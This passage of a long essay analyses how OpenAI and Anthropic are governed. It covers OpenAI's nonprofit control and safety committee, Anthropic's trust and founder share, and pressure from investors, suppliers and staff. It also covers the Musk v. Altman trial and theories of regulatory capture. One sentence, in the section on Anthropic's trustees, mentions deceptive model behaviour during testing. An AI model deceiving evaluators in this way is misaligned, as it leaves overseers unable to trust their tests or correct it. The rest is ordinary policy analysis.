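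The Foundation's own money raises a similar concern. Its warrant pays out if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which might bias the SSC's decisions on releases. Paragraph 8 would not plainly forbid this, since the proceeds would go to charity.

### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. No ordinary company would make this promise. The Charter leaves the details to later agreements, but suggests as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

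OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared a race late in development that left no time for precautions. Suppose two careful labs are each a year away from AGI. Both would like to spend six more months on testing, but neither dares to because the other would get there first. If one drops out and lends its researchers and computers to the other, the other can take the six months. In terms of the simple model above, the lab that drops out gives up most of its profit (*P*) for the mission (*M*). A lab that counted being first as part of its mission would never agree to that, so the promise supports the reading that the mission is about what happens to humanity rather than who builds AGI.

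It is debatable how far OpenAI is now bound to act on its Charter. Under paragraph 4 of the memorandum, the company must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice lists the use of those principles among the commitments it secured, and Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in that office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group adds that the promise to use the principles would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't there, which leaves OpenAI with a much weaker duty to act on the Charter than to publish it.

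Someone who wanted to enforce the promise could combine it with paragraph 8. The Charter gives safety as the reason for stepping aside, so the decision is arguably a safety and security issue, and the directors would then have to ignore what it cost investors. This argument is reasonable but untested. The greater difficulty is that OpenAI itself judges whether the other project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to succeeding. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not careful enough. If each lab believes that it is the safest, neither will find that the other has met the condition.

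### The attorneys general as a backstop

The nonprofit's directors hold all of these powers, and they might stop caring about the mission or neglect it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if the directors breach their duties. According to Not For Private Gain, that would include a case in which the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no control over the company, so the attorneys general would have had almost nothing to supervise.

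Under paragraph 19, California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the rights of the control shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must also be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

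An attorney general who disliked a transaction could not veto it, and would have three weeks from receiving notice to talk OpenAI out of it or prepare to go to court. The office would be reviewing one of the world's most valuable private companies, on a subject in which it has little expertise, alongside all its other work. It has some leverage, because its decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, and it expressly reserved all its rights. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control while both attorneys general were reviewing it. Whether or not they caused that change, OpenAI did not treat their review as a formality.

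### Anthropic's duty to balance

No charity controls Anthropic. Like the directors of any public benefit corporation, its directors must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of other people the company affects, and the mission. They must do this even when they decide whether a model is safe to release, because no rule requires them to consider only the mission on safety questions.

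The case for this duty is that it lets directors turn down money. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could also have weighed the effect on the public. If a company with a poor safety record made a huge offer for Anthropic, Anthropic's directors could lawfully refuse.

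Directors are allowed to turn down money, but they are not required to. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law protects their balancing decisions if those decisions are informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve them. A board could meet this standard whether it delayed a model for six months or released it the next day. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. There is no precedent yet for a company of this size, since the other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

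Private enforcement of the duty is weak, but Anthropic's listing has made it easier to attempt. Under section 367 of the same law, shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion, so only very large investors could have sued, and few of them would have wanted more safety at their own expense. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a well-funded charity that thought Anthropic was neglecting its mission could now buy enough shares to sue.

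Such a lawsuit would probably lose in court, because directors can meet the legal standard so easily. The same section of the law also lets shareholders sue if they think Anthropic spends too much on its mission, and they would find it just as hard to win. The law mostly protects whatever the directors decide, so it matters who picks them.

### The trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public or give them the right incentives. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is supposed to provide that accountability and those incentives. It elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. A director who always sided with investors would risk losing the seat, and the trustees making that decision would have no money at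 stake.

The trust has five places, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. As Zinner explains, the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in October:

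- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security

All four trustees have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, which makes them harder to pressure. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, though, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, it should be good at noticing when a chief executive misleads the board, but less good at detecting deceptive model behavior during testing.

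Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, therefore overstates the trust's power when it describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can advise, and they receive advance notice of certain major actions. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops. To prevent such a transfer, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. They would also need time to stop a release that might be days away, whereas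 OpenAI's SSC can halt a release itself.

The trust's majority on the board is also thin. Zinner notes that one of its four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trustees have full discretion over only three of the seven seats. In early October 2026 one of the four was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The trustees can restore their majority by filling the seat. But for about five months, the board lacked the majority independent of investors and founders that it was supposed to have. If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been tied, and loops explains that the charter of the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

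### The founders' share and the partners' stock

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the seven co-founders control through their single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how much stock Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning to buyers of ordinary Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. The founders keep this power even as they give away 80% of their wealth, as each has pledged to do.

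A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the outside shareholders decide. While all seven founders remain in the group, four can settle any general vote. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This protects the mission from other shareholders. Activist investors who wanted to cut the safety budget could not win a board seat without the founders' support, and a hostile buyer could not win a merger vote. But the arrangement also makes the founders hard to check. Their share protects the mission only as long as they put it first, and they are also among the company's largest shareholders. The trust's Class T share has no end date, so the trust will remain if the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on.

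Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, describes the position of public investors as "you can buy a share, not a say". Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google have even less say, because their Class N stock has no votes. When a partner sells this stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A shares with one vote each, but Class A holders' combined share of the vote stays at 49.9%, so the new votes only dilute those of other Class A holders.

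Contracts can also give partners influence over a company, however. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but adds that nobody has shown that a supplier used these rights to pressure the company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A partner without a vote can therefore give the directors a strong reason to care about sales.

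### Who can overrule the trust

A trust that elects most of the board protects the mission only if the people it is meant to restrain can't abolish it. Anthropic has never made its trust impossible to change. In the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. The designers called this a failsafe. The trustees choose their own successors, so without it nobody else could correct them if they became incompetent or eccentric.

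*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the stockholders could amend the trust, and that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. If two or three big investors together had enough votes, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors didn't object to how they used it.

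By October 2026 it was still difficult for outsiders to tell whether shareholders could override Anthropic's trust. loops found no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that let them do so. The certificate allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, was not public either. The complaint about this secrecy was fair, because a company whose purpose is to benefit humanity has little excuse for not disclosing who can change how it is governed.

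When it listed, Anthropic changed this arrangement by creating a new Class E stock for its employees, excluding the co-founders. The stock carries no claim on profits, and its holders vote only on what the Anthropic prospectus calls "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders already control the general vote, so the employees are the main obstacle to their doing so.

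This is better than an override held by large investors. Amazon and Google have no general votes, and no coalition of outside shareholders can outvote the founders. It is also a reasonable failsafe, because a trustee who wanted to wreck the company would have to contend with both the founders and the staff. Many of the staff joined because of the mission and understand the technology better than the trustees do.

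But a check on management matters most when nearly everyone inside the company wants to go ahead and nothing else would stop them. The trustees would then be opposing both the founders and the employees. Employees also own shares and may well be loyal to their leaders. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board that had dismissed him. The trust can therefore probably hold out against investors, or against founders who have lost the confidence of their staff, but not against a united company.

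### Excluding shareholders' money or weighing it

The two companies have put their strongest protections in different places.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders control the vote for the other three |
| Duty in safety decisions | Consider only the mission | Balance stockholders, people affected and the mission |
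| Power to halt a release | The SSC has it directly | The trust can act only through directors |
| Governing body's own stake | About 26% at the recapitalisation, plus a warrant | None |
| Who can undo the arrangement | The Foundation's board, after notice to California's attorney general | The founders together with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Public enforcement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No equivalent agreement |

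In the invented example of the delayed release, a fifth month of testing was worth $1 billion to the mission and cost investors $2 billion. OpenAI's directors would have to approve that month if the lab could afford it, because they are not allowed to consider the investors' loss. Anthropic's directors could lawfully approve or refuse it. On paper, OpenAI has the stricter rule, and the only one that a public official can enforce.

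Anthropic's design depends more than OpenAI's on who chooses the directors. Anthropic gives its directors a vague duty but tries to ensure that most of them are chosen by people with nothing to gain from a higher share price. OpenAI gives its directors a precise duty, but most of the people who enforce it for the nonprofit also run the company, and the nonprofit gets richer when the share price rises. Because of these conflicts of interest, OpenAI's precise duty may protect the mission no better than a vague duty with independent enforcers.

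The designs also differ in scope. OpenAI's mission-only rule applies to safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying, its directors may weigh profit against the mission much as Anthropic's do. If a proposed law would make AI safer but cost OpenAI money, paragraph 8 does not clearly stop its directors from opposing the law for the shareholders' sake. Anthropic's directors could oppose it too, but a majority of them would have to answer to trustees who own no shares.

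## The case that investors and insiders steer the lab

Investors cannot choose most of the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic. Critics think this matters less than it seems, because investors, suppliers and staff can withhold the money, computing and labor a lab needs. If the lab loses its computing or most of its engineers, the board keeps all its legal powers but has little left to govern.

### Amoral drift

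The economists Hart and Zingales named amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They describe a company that can choose a clean or a dirty way of working. The clean way earns $100 and harms nobody, while the dirty way earns $150 but does $60 of damage to other people, so the public is better off with the clean way. Suppose most shareholders agree and would vote for the clean way.

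A bidder who cares only about money can still get the company to switch to the dirty method. The bidder offers $120 for the whole company and announces that if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused to sell will be bought out at a price that values the company at $110. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, so refusing won't keep the company clean and may cost the shareholder money. Nearly everyone sells, and the bidder switches to the dirty method and makes $30. No public-spirited bidder will do the reverse, because they would pay $150 for a company and then run it to earn $100. Directors who foresee this have a reason to choose the dirty method themselves.

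Hart and Zingales thought such takeovers had become rare in the United States. Delaware's courts have made two-price offers very difficult, and a defence called a poison pill effectively forces a bidder to win a vote first. They still expected some drift to continue, because many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

Neither cause fits the two labs well. Nobody can buy Anthropic against its founders' wishes or OpenAI against the Foundation's, and both boards know they may consider more than shareholders' financial returns. The labs have also adopted some of the remedies that Hart and Zingales discuss. Anthropic's founders kept most of the general votes, and its trustees choose their own successors. OpenAI's foundation holds a large block of shares, as the Carlsberg Foundation does in the brewer Carlsberg. But Hart and Zingales thought that boards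 that choose their own successors suited charities better than businesses, where such boards also protect incompetent managers, and they wondered whether benefit corporations could write missions clear enough to enforce.

The law professor Tallarita applied the idea to OpenAI in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), a few weeks after its board dismissed Altman and he returned. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his lessons: a company serious about a social purpose must "constrain the power of both investors and executives", and even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive.

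*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, proposes that employees and large technology companies can push a lab towards profit even when shareholders can't. It calls them *superstakeholders*, because they own a stake in the lab's future profits and also supply something the lab cannot easily replace. If they dislike a decision, they can stop the lab's work instead of just selling their stake, as an ordinary shareholder might. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic built their defences against shareholders when they needed them against superstakeholders.

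Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary corporation. If legal form mattered much, the first two should behave differently from Google, but Lévesque argues that all three converge on profit because they must all pay the rising costs of training and running AI. *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque's summary of the same research, adds that stock market listings increase the financial pressure but also give activists new opportunities to act as shareholders.

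Convergence is weaker evidence that investors steer the labs than it looks. In the simple model, a lab with no slack behaves like a profit maximiser however much it cares about its mission, and so does a lab whose leaders count being first as part of that mission. Showing that investors steer the labs requires evidence of what they asked for and whether they got it.

### The next funding round

The best evidence comes from OpenAI. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, later committed $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely. These terms gave investors no vote, but they meant OpenAI could lose billions of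 dollars if the nonprofit's directors kept the old structure.

Lovely obtained a letter that OpenAI's lawyers sent to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025. The lawyers wrote that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of how the nonprofit governed the company. Lovely thinks this contradicts an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more than OpenAI wanted in the October round, but both could be true, since a round can fill up even when many investors refuse. OpenAI also had a reason to stress investors' reluctance, because it was asking the attorney general not to block the restructuring. Still, the letter makes it hard to argue that investors never minded the old structure.

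Investors and insiders got much of what they wanted. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) lists the features that OpenAI's plan of late 2024 would have affected: the nonprofit's undisputed control, the caps on investors' and employees' returns, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profits. The caps are gone, and the nonprofit no longer manages the business. The old operating agreement gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" in everything the company did, but the equivalent rule now covers only safety and security.

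When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, SoftBank's finance chief said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed". SoftBank may not have cared who appointed the directors as long as the caps on investors' returns were removed, or it may have judged the remaining control too weak to worry about. Either way, the investors accepted less than the 2024 plan had offered them, and the attorneys general were reviewing the deal at the time. This is the clearest documented case of investors changing how a mission-governed lab works, though it does not show them reversing a decision about the safety of a particular model.

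Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, so its investors had fewer changes to ask for. Their pressure may instead affect how the company describes itself. Mowshowitz, who read the October 2026 filing closely, thought Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the listing has made future sacrifices for safety a little harder, because shareholders could complain that they weren't warned.

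### Computing contracts

A lab's largest investors are often its suppliers too. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft protected the nonprofit's mission by letting Microsoft use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened, so it could have denied OpenAI's biggest investor access to the most valuable technology OpenAI might ever make. But in the October 2025 recapitalisation, OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration that it had built AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI.

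OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI may now offer its models and products on other companies' platforms, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its technology achieves by then.

Microsoft gained ground on AGI but lost its exclusive position, which suggests that it could not dictate terms. The nonprofit did worse, because its board gave up the power to declare AGI, which no investor could override. Nobody knows whether the board would have used that power, because declaring AGI would have started an enormous legal fight with Microsoft, which ran the lab's servers.

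Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, it took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including its share of revenue, about twice the $11.9 billion it had actually invested since 2019. OpenAI accounts for roughly 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an estimate reported by both 陆 and Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft would therefore badly hurt itself by switching off OpenAI's servers.

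Microsoft has an interest in OpenAI growing as fast as possible. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Anthropic in April 2026. It invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic will therefore buy at least $3 of computing for every dollar that Amazon has invested or might still invest.

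Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* treats the cloud as a way for technology companies to control others without owning them. Suppliers can exert this control without contacting a lab's directors. According to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Anthropic's October filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A lab that rents computing by the hour saves some money when it holds back a model, because it has fewer customers to serve. With long leases, it owes the rent regardless, so a delay costs it nearly all the revenue the model would have earned. Leases signed this year can therefore make it more expensive to delay a model in 2028, regardless of who is on the board by then.

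But the directors approved these computing contracts, or chose the managers who did. A board that wanted to keep its freedom to delay could have ordered less computing and accepted slower growth. The contracts are evidence of pressure only if the lab had no real choice. Even without pressure, a mission-minded board might have signed them to stay at the frontier.

### Employees' shares and the threat to leave

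Young companies pay their staff partly in shares because they cannot afford to compete for scarce engineers in cash. Employees who earn only a salary prefer a stable company, since they gain little if it succeeds and lose their jobs if it fails. Shares give employees a reason to favor risky plans, because they gain a great deal if one works. Skilled AI developers can also find new jobs quickly, so failure hurts them less than it would most people.

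In a deal that closed in February 2024, OpenAI employees sold shares to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued the company at $80 billion. The company had been valued at $29 billion the year before, so shares worth $1 million at the earlier price now sold for about $2.8 million.

That sale was already under way when the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. Some outside investors began to back out of buying employees' shares and considered valuing them at zero. Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, and about 90% of them signed a letter threatening to accept unless Altman came back.

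The employees' reasons for signing are disputed. In the letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted for money. A former employee who had signed told Lovely that this was "a blatant lie", that people had millions of dollars at stake, and that colleagues kept discussing how the crisis would affect the sale. The former employee also said that many employees did not trust Altman but thought the company would die if they refused to sign. One anonymous account can't establish the motives of some 700 people, and loyalty, fear and money all gave them reason to sign that week. Whatever their reasons for leaving, the board could not run a lab without staff.

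The threat was credible because one company was ready to hire everyone and already had the computing and rights to much of the technology. Anthropic buys computing from several competing suppliers, and probably none of them could take in its whole staff over a weekend. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need employees' support to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would give employees a different kind of power. An employee who owns shares might then have to choose between supporting the trustees' judgement and protecting money meant for a house or retirement.

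Staff departures can also serve the mission. Anthropic exists because seven people left OpenAI, and a lab that uses its values to recruit staff risks losing them if it abandons those values. Whether the threat of departures pushes a lab toward its mission or away from it depends on who works there and how much of their wealth is in the company.

The Harvard Law Review chapter considers ways to pay employees without giving them a reason to hurry. A lab could grant them more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. The chapter suggests having a body like Anthropic's trust measure safety, since a board drifting away from the lab's social goals could manipulate the scores. Timing is a harder problem, because such awards usually pay out after about three years and the worst harms may take much longer to appear. A lab could also pay its staff in cash and borrow from lenders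 who waive repayment if it meets its social goals, or who receive shares if it abandons them. According to the chapter, enough lenders probably wouldn't accept those terms.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind had a single owner rather than a group of investors. Google bought the London lab in 2014, and the lab's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal form within the corporate group. They considered a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without success. In 2023, Google merged the lab with its Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind.

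The founders had little bargaining power. They had already sold the company to Google. It lost £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google for money. If the founders had resigned, Google would have kept the research, the computers and most of the staff.

Google's refusal supports the view that whoever pays for a lab ends up in charge of it. But Google owned DeepMind outright and held every vote, so the refusal is weak evidence about labs whose investors have less control. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their governance structures before the largest investments, and investors then had to decide whether to accept those structures. If anything, DeepMind's experience suggests that founders who want legal limits on an owner should get them before selling.

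### Leaders who serve themselves

Some critics worry less about investors than about the people who run the labs. If investors steered a lab, its leaders would give way when investors objected. Leaders who steered it for their own benefit would instead try to stay free of both investors and trustees, and would benefit from a structure that protects the mission from shareholders. Hart and Zingales acknowledged this danger. Ethical aims are hard to measure, so directors who are allowed to pursue them can present self-interest as principle.

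Anthropic's founders are the obvious example of insiders who could steer a lab, because their single share outvotes all other shareholders on general matters. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. This could preserve the mission, or it could make the trustees less independent than they look. Existing trustees chose the later ones, which weakens the founders' connection to the trustees but does not remove it.

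Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which worries Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law. She told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote, so he is not part of the overlap that worries Aprill.

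### Musk v. Altman

The fullest public evidence about OpenAI's leaders came from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk had given OpenAI's nonprofit tens of millions of dollars in its early years, and he argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the nonprofit's purpose. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, breached that duty and enriched themselves by turning the charity's work into a business, and that Microsoft helped them. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit and both men removed from their posts.

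The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. Musk's lawyers also used Brockman's private journal from 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company. In one entry Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he worried that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit if they switched to a for-profit form a few months later.

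Altman's financial interest was less direct. He has long said that he owns no shares in OpenAI, but according to evidence at the trial, he held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with it. A chief executive with such holdings can gain from OpenAI's contracts with those companies even if he owns none of its shares.

The journal shows that at least one founder thought about his own fortune while deciding what OpenAI should become, but not that the fortune decided the matter. OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, and someone with no interest in wealth could have reached the same conclusion. The size of Brockman's stake is stronger evidence. He chaired the nonprofit's board for years, and the nondistribution constraint would have kept him from receiving any of its surplus. The for-profit subsidiary allowed him to become a billionaire many times over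 from work the charity had begun. OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes and barred those who did from voting where their interests clashed with the mission, but such rules limit directors' influence less effectively than their votes.

Musk was an awkward defender of the charity because he owned a competing AI company, and emails from 2017 showed that he had wanted majority ownership and control of a for-profit OpenAI. OpenAI argued that he had known about its plans for years and sued only when OpenAI became a threat to his business.

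The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. This cleared OpenAI's leaders of liability to Musk, but no court decided whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether the leaders had breached it. Another donor might struggle to revive the accusation, because nonprofit law usually leaves such suits to the organisation's own directors and the attorney general, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already negotiated their own settlement.

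### What defenders reply

Defenders of the labs can point out that investors have accepted very little voting power. Buyers of Anthropic's ordinary shares knew that the founders would win any general vote, yet they paid more than the company had first asked. Investors who expected to steer the company would presumably have asked for more voting power.

In Hart and Zingales's model, however, investors pay for the profit they expect, so a company they expect to stay clean is worth less to them. If buyers had thought the trust would sacrifice a lot of profit, they should have offered less for the shares. Anthropic was growing so fast that they may have expected a sacrifice and bought anyway, but strong demand at a high price is at least as consistent with the belief that the mission will cost them little.

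The reply about strategic partners is stronger. Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic, and they compete with each other to supply it. The lack of votes does not refute the superstakeholder argument, which does not depend on them, but each supplier has less leverage when a lab has several. OpenAI now has more than one supplier as well, and the dependence on Microsoft that Altman described in his remark about paralysis has since become much less one-sided.

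All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which suggests that getting rich is not their main motive. The pledge does less to remove their incentive to grow the company, because a founder who plans to give away a fortune can do more good with a larger one. It also doesn't reduce the appeal of running one of the most important companies in the world.

In a paper described by Governance Intelligence, the scholars Fried and Reiter agree with critics that there is a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" between investors who want profit and directors who must protect humanity. But they argue that people have paid far too little attention to the possibility that the directors win and sacrifice investors' money to goals such as AI safety or social activism. Investors' terms at OpenAI suggest that some of them had considered this risk.

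## The case that these labs support regulation to protect their position

Rules cost money and most companies lobby against them, but these labs keep asking for regulation. Critics argue that this is consistent with investors and insiders steering the labs, because a rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if it hurts the company's competitors more.

### Why a company might want rules

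The classic argument comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase in the article. A government can do things an industry can't do for itself, such as keeping out new firms or holding back a substitute product. The firms that benefit lobby harder than their customers because the firms are few and each gains a lot, while the customers are many and each loses a little.

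Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, which was the business trucks could most easily take from them.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might accept higher costs in order to raise its rivals' costs. A company that cuts its prices to ruin a rival loses money first and can only hope to earn it back later. Raising the rival's costs works faster, because the rival must immediately charge more or sell less, and the strategy can be profitable even if the rival survives. In a well-known example from American coal mining, a small operator accused the large companies of agreeing with the miners' union on high wages across the industry. The large companies used more machines and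 fewer miners for each ton of coal, so high wages hurt them less.

Neither theory explains why voters put up with such rules. The economist Yandle offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, based on laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had the money to reward them for it. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, one of America's two antitrust agencies. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes his conclusion that industry wants "protection from competition, from technological change", and from losses. He later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but economists have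 applied it to subjects including antitrust law and trade treaties.

### An invented example: a $20 million rule

Suppose a new law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on audits, lawyers and security staff. That is about 0.07% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million, which is probably more than its whole profit. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue would cover the $20 million in under three hours.

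Now suppose the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 20% of revenue | 0 |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $30 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% |

With the exemption, the smallest company has a slight advantage over the giant instead of a disadvantage. The company with $600 million in revenue doesn't qualify, and still pays 50 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. A startup just under the limit also has a reason to stop growing, since passing $500 million would cost it 4% of its revenue.

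Supporting the law without the exemption only pays if the large company gains more than the $20 million it spends. If it keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales, it needs $50 million in new sales. That is half the sales of one $100 million rival, which is a lot to hope for, but only 5% of the combined sales of twenty $50 million rivals. So the motive is plausible where there are many small competitors to take sales from. It is much weaker where the competitors are also large, because a rule that costs $20 million does nothing to protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google.

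### Altman asks for licences

Critics' first big example was Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain capability and could take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

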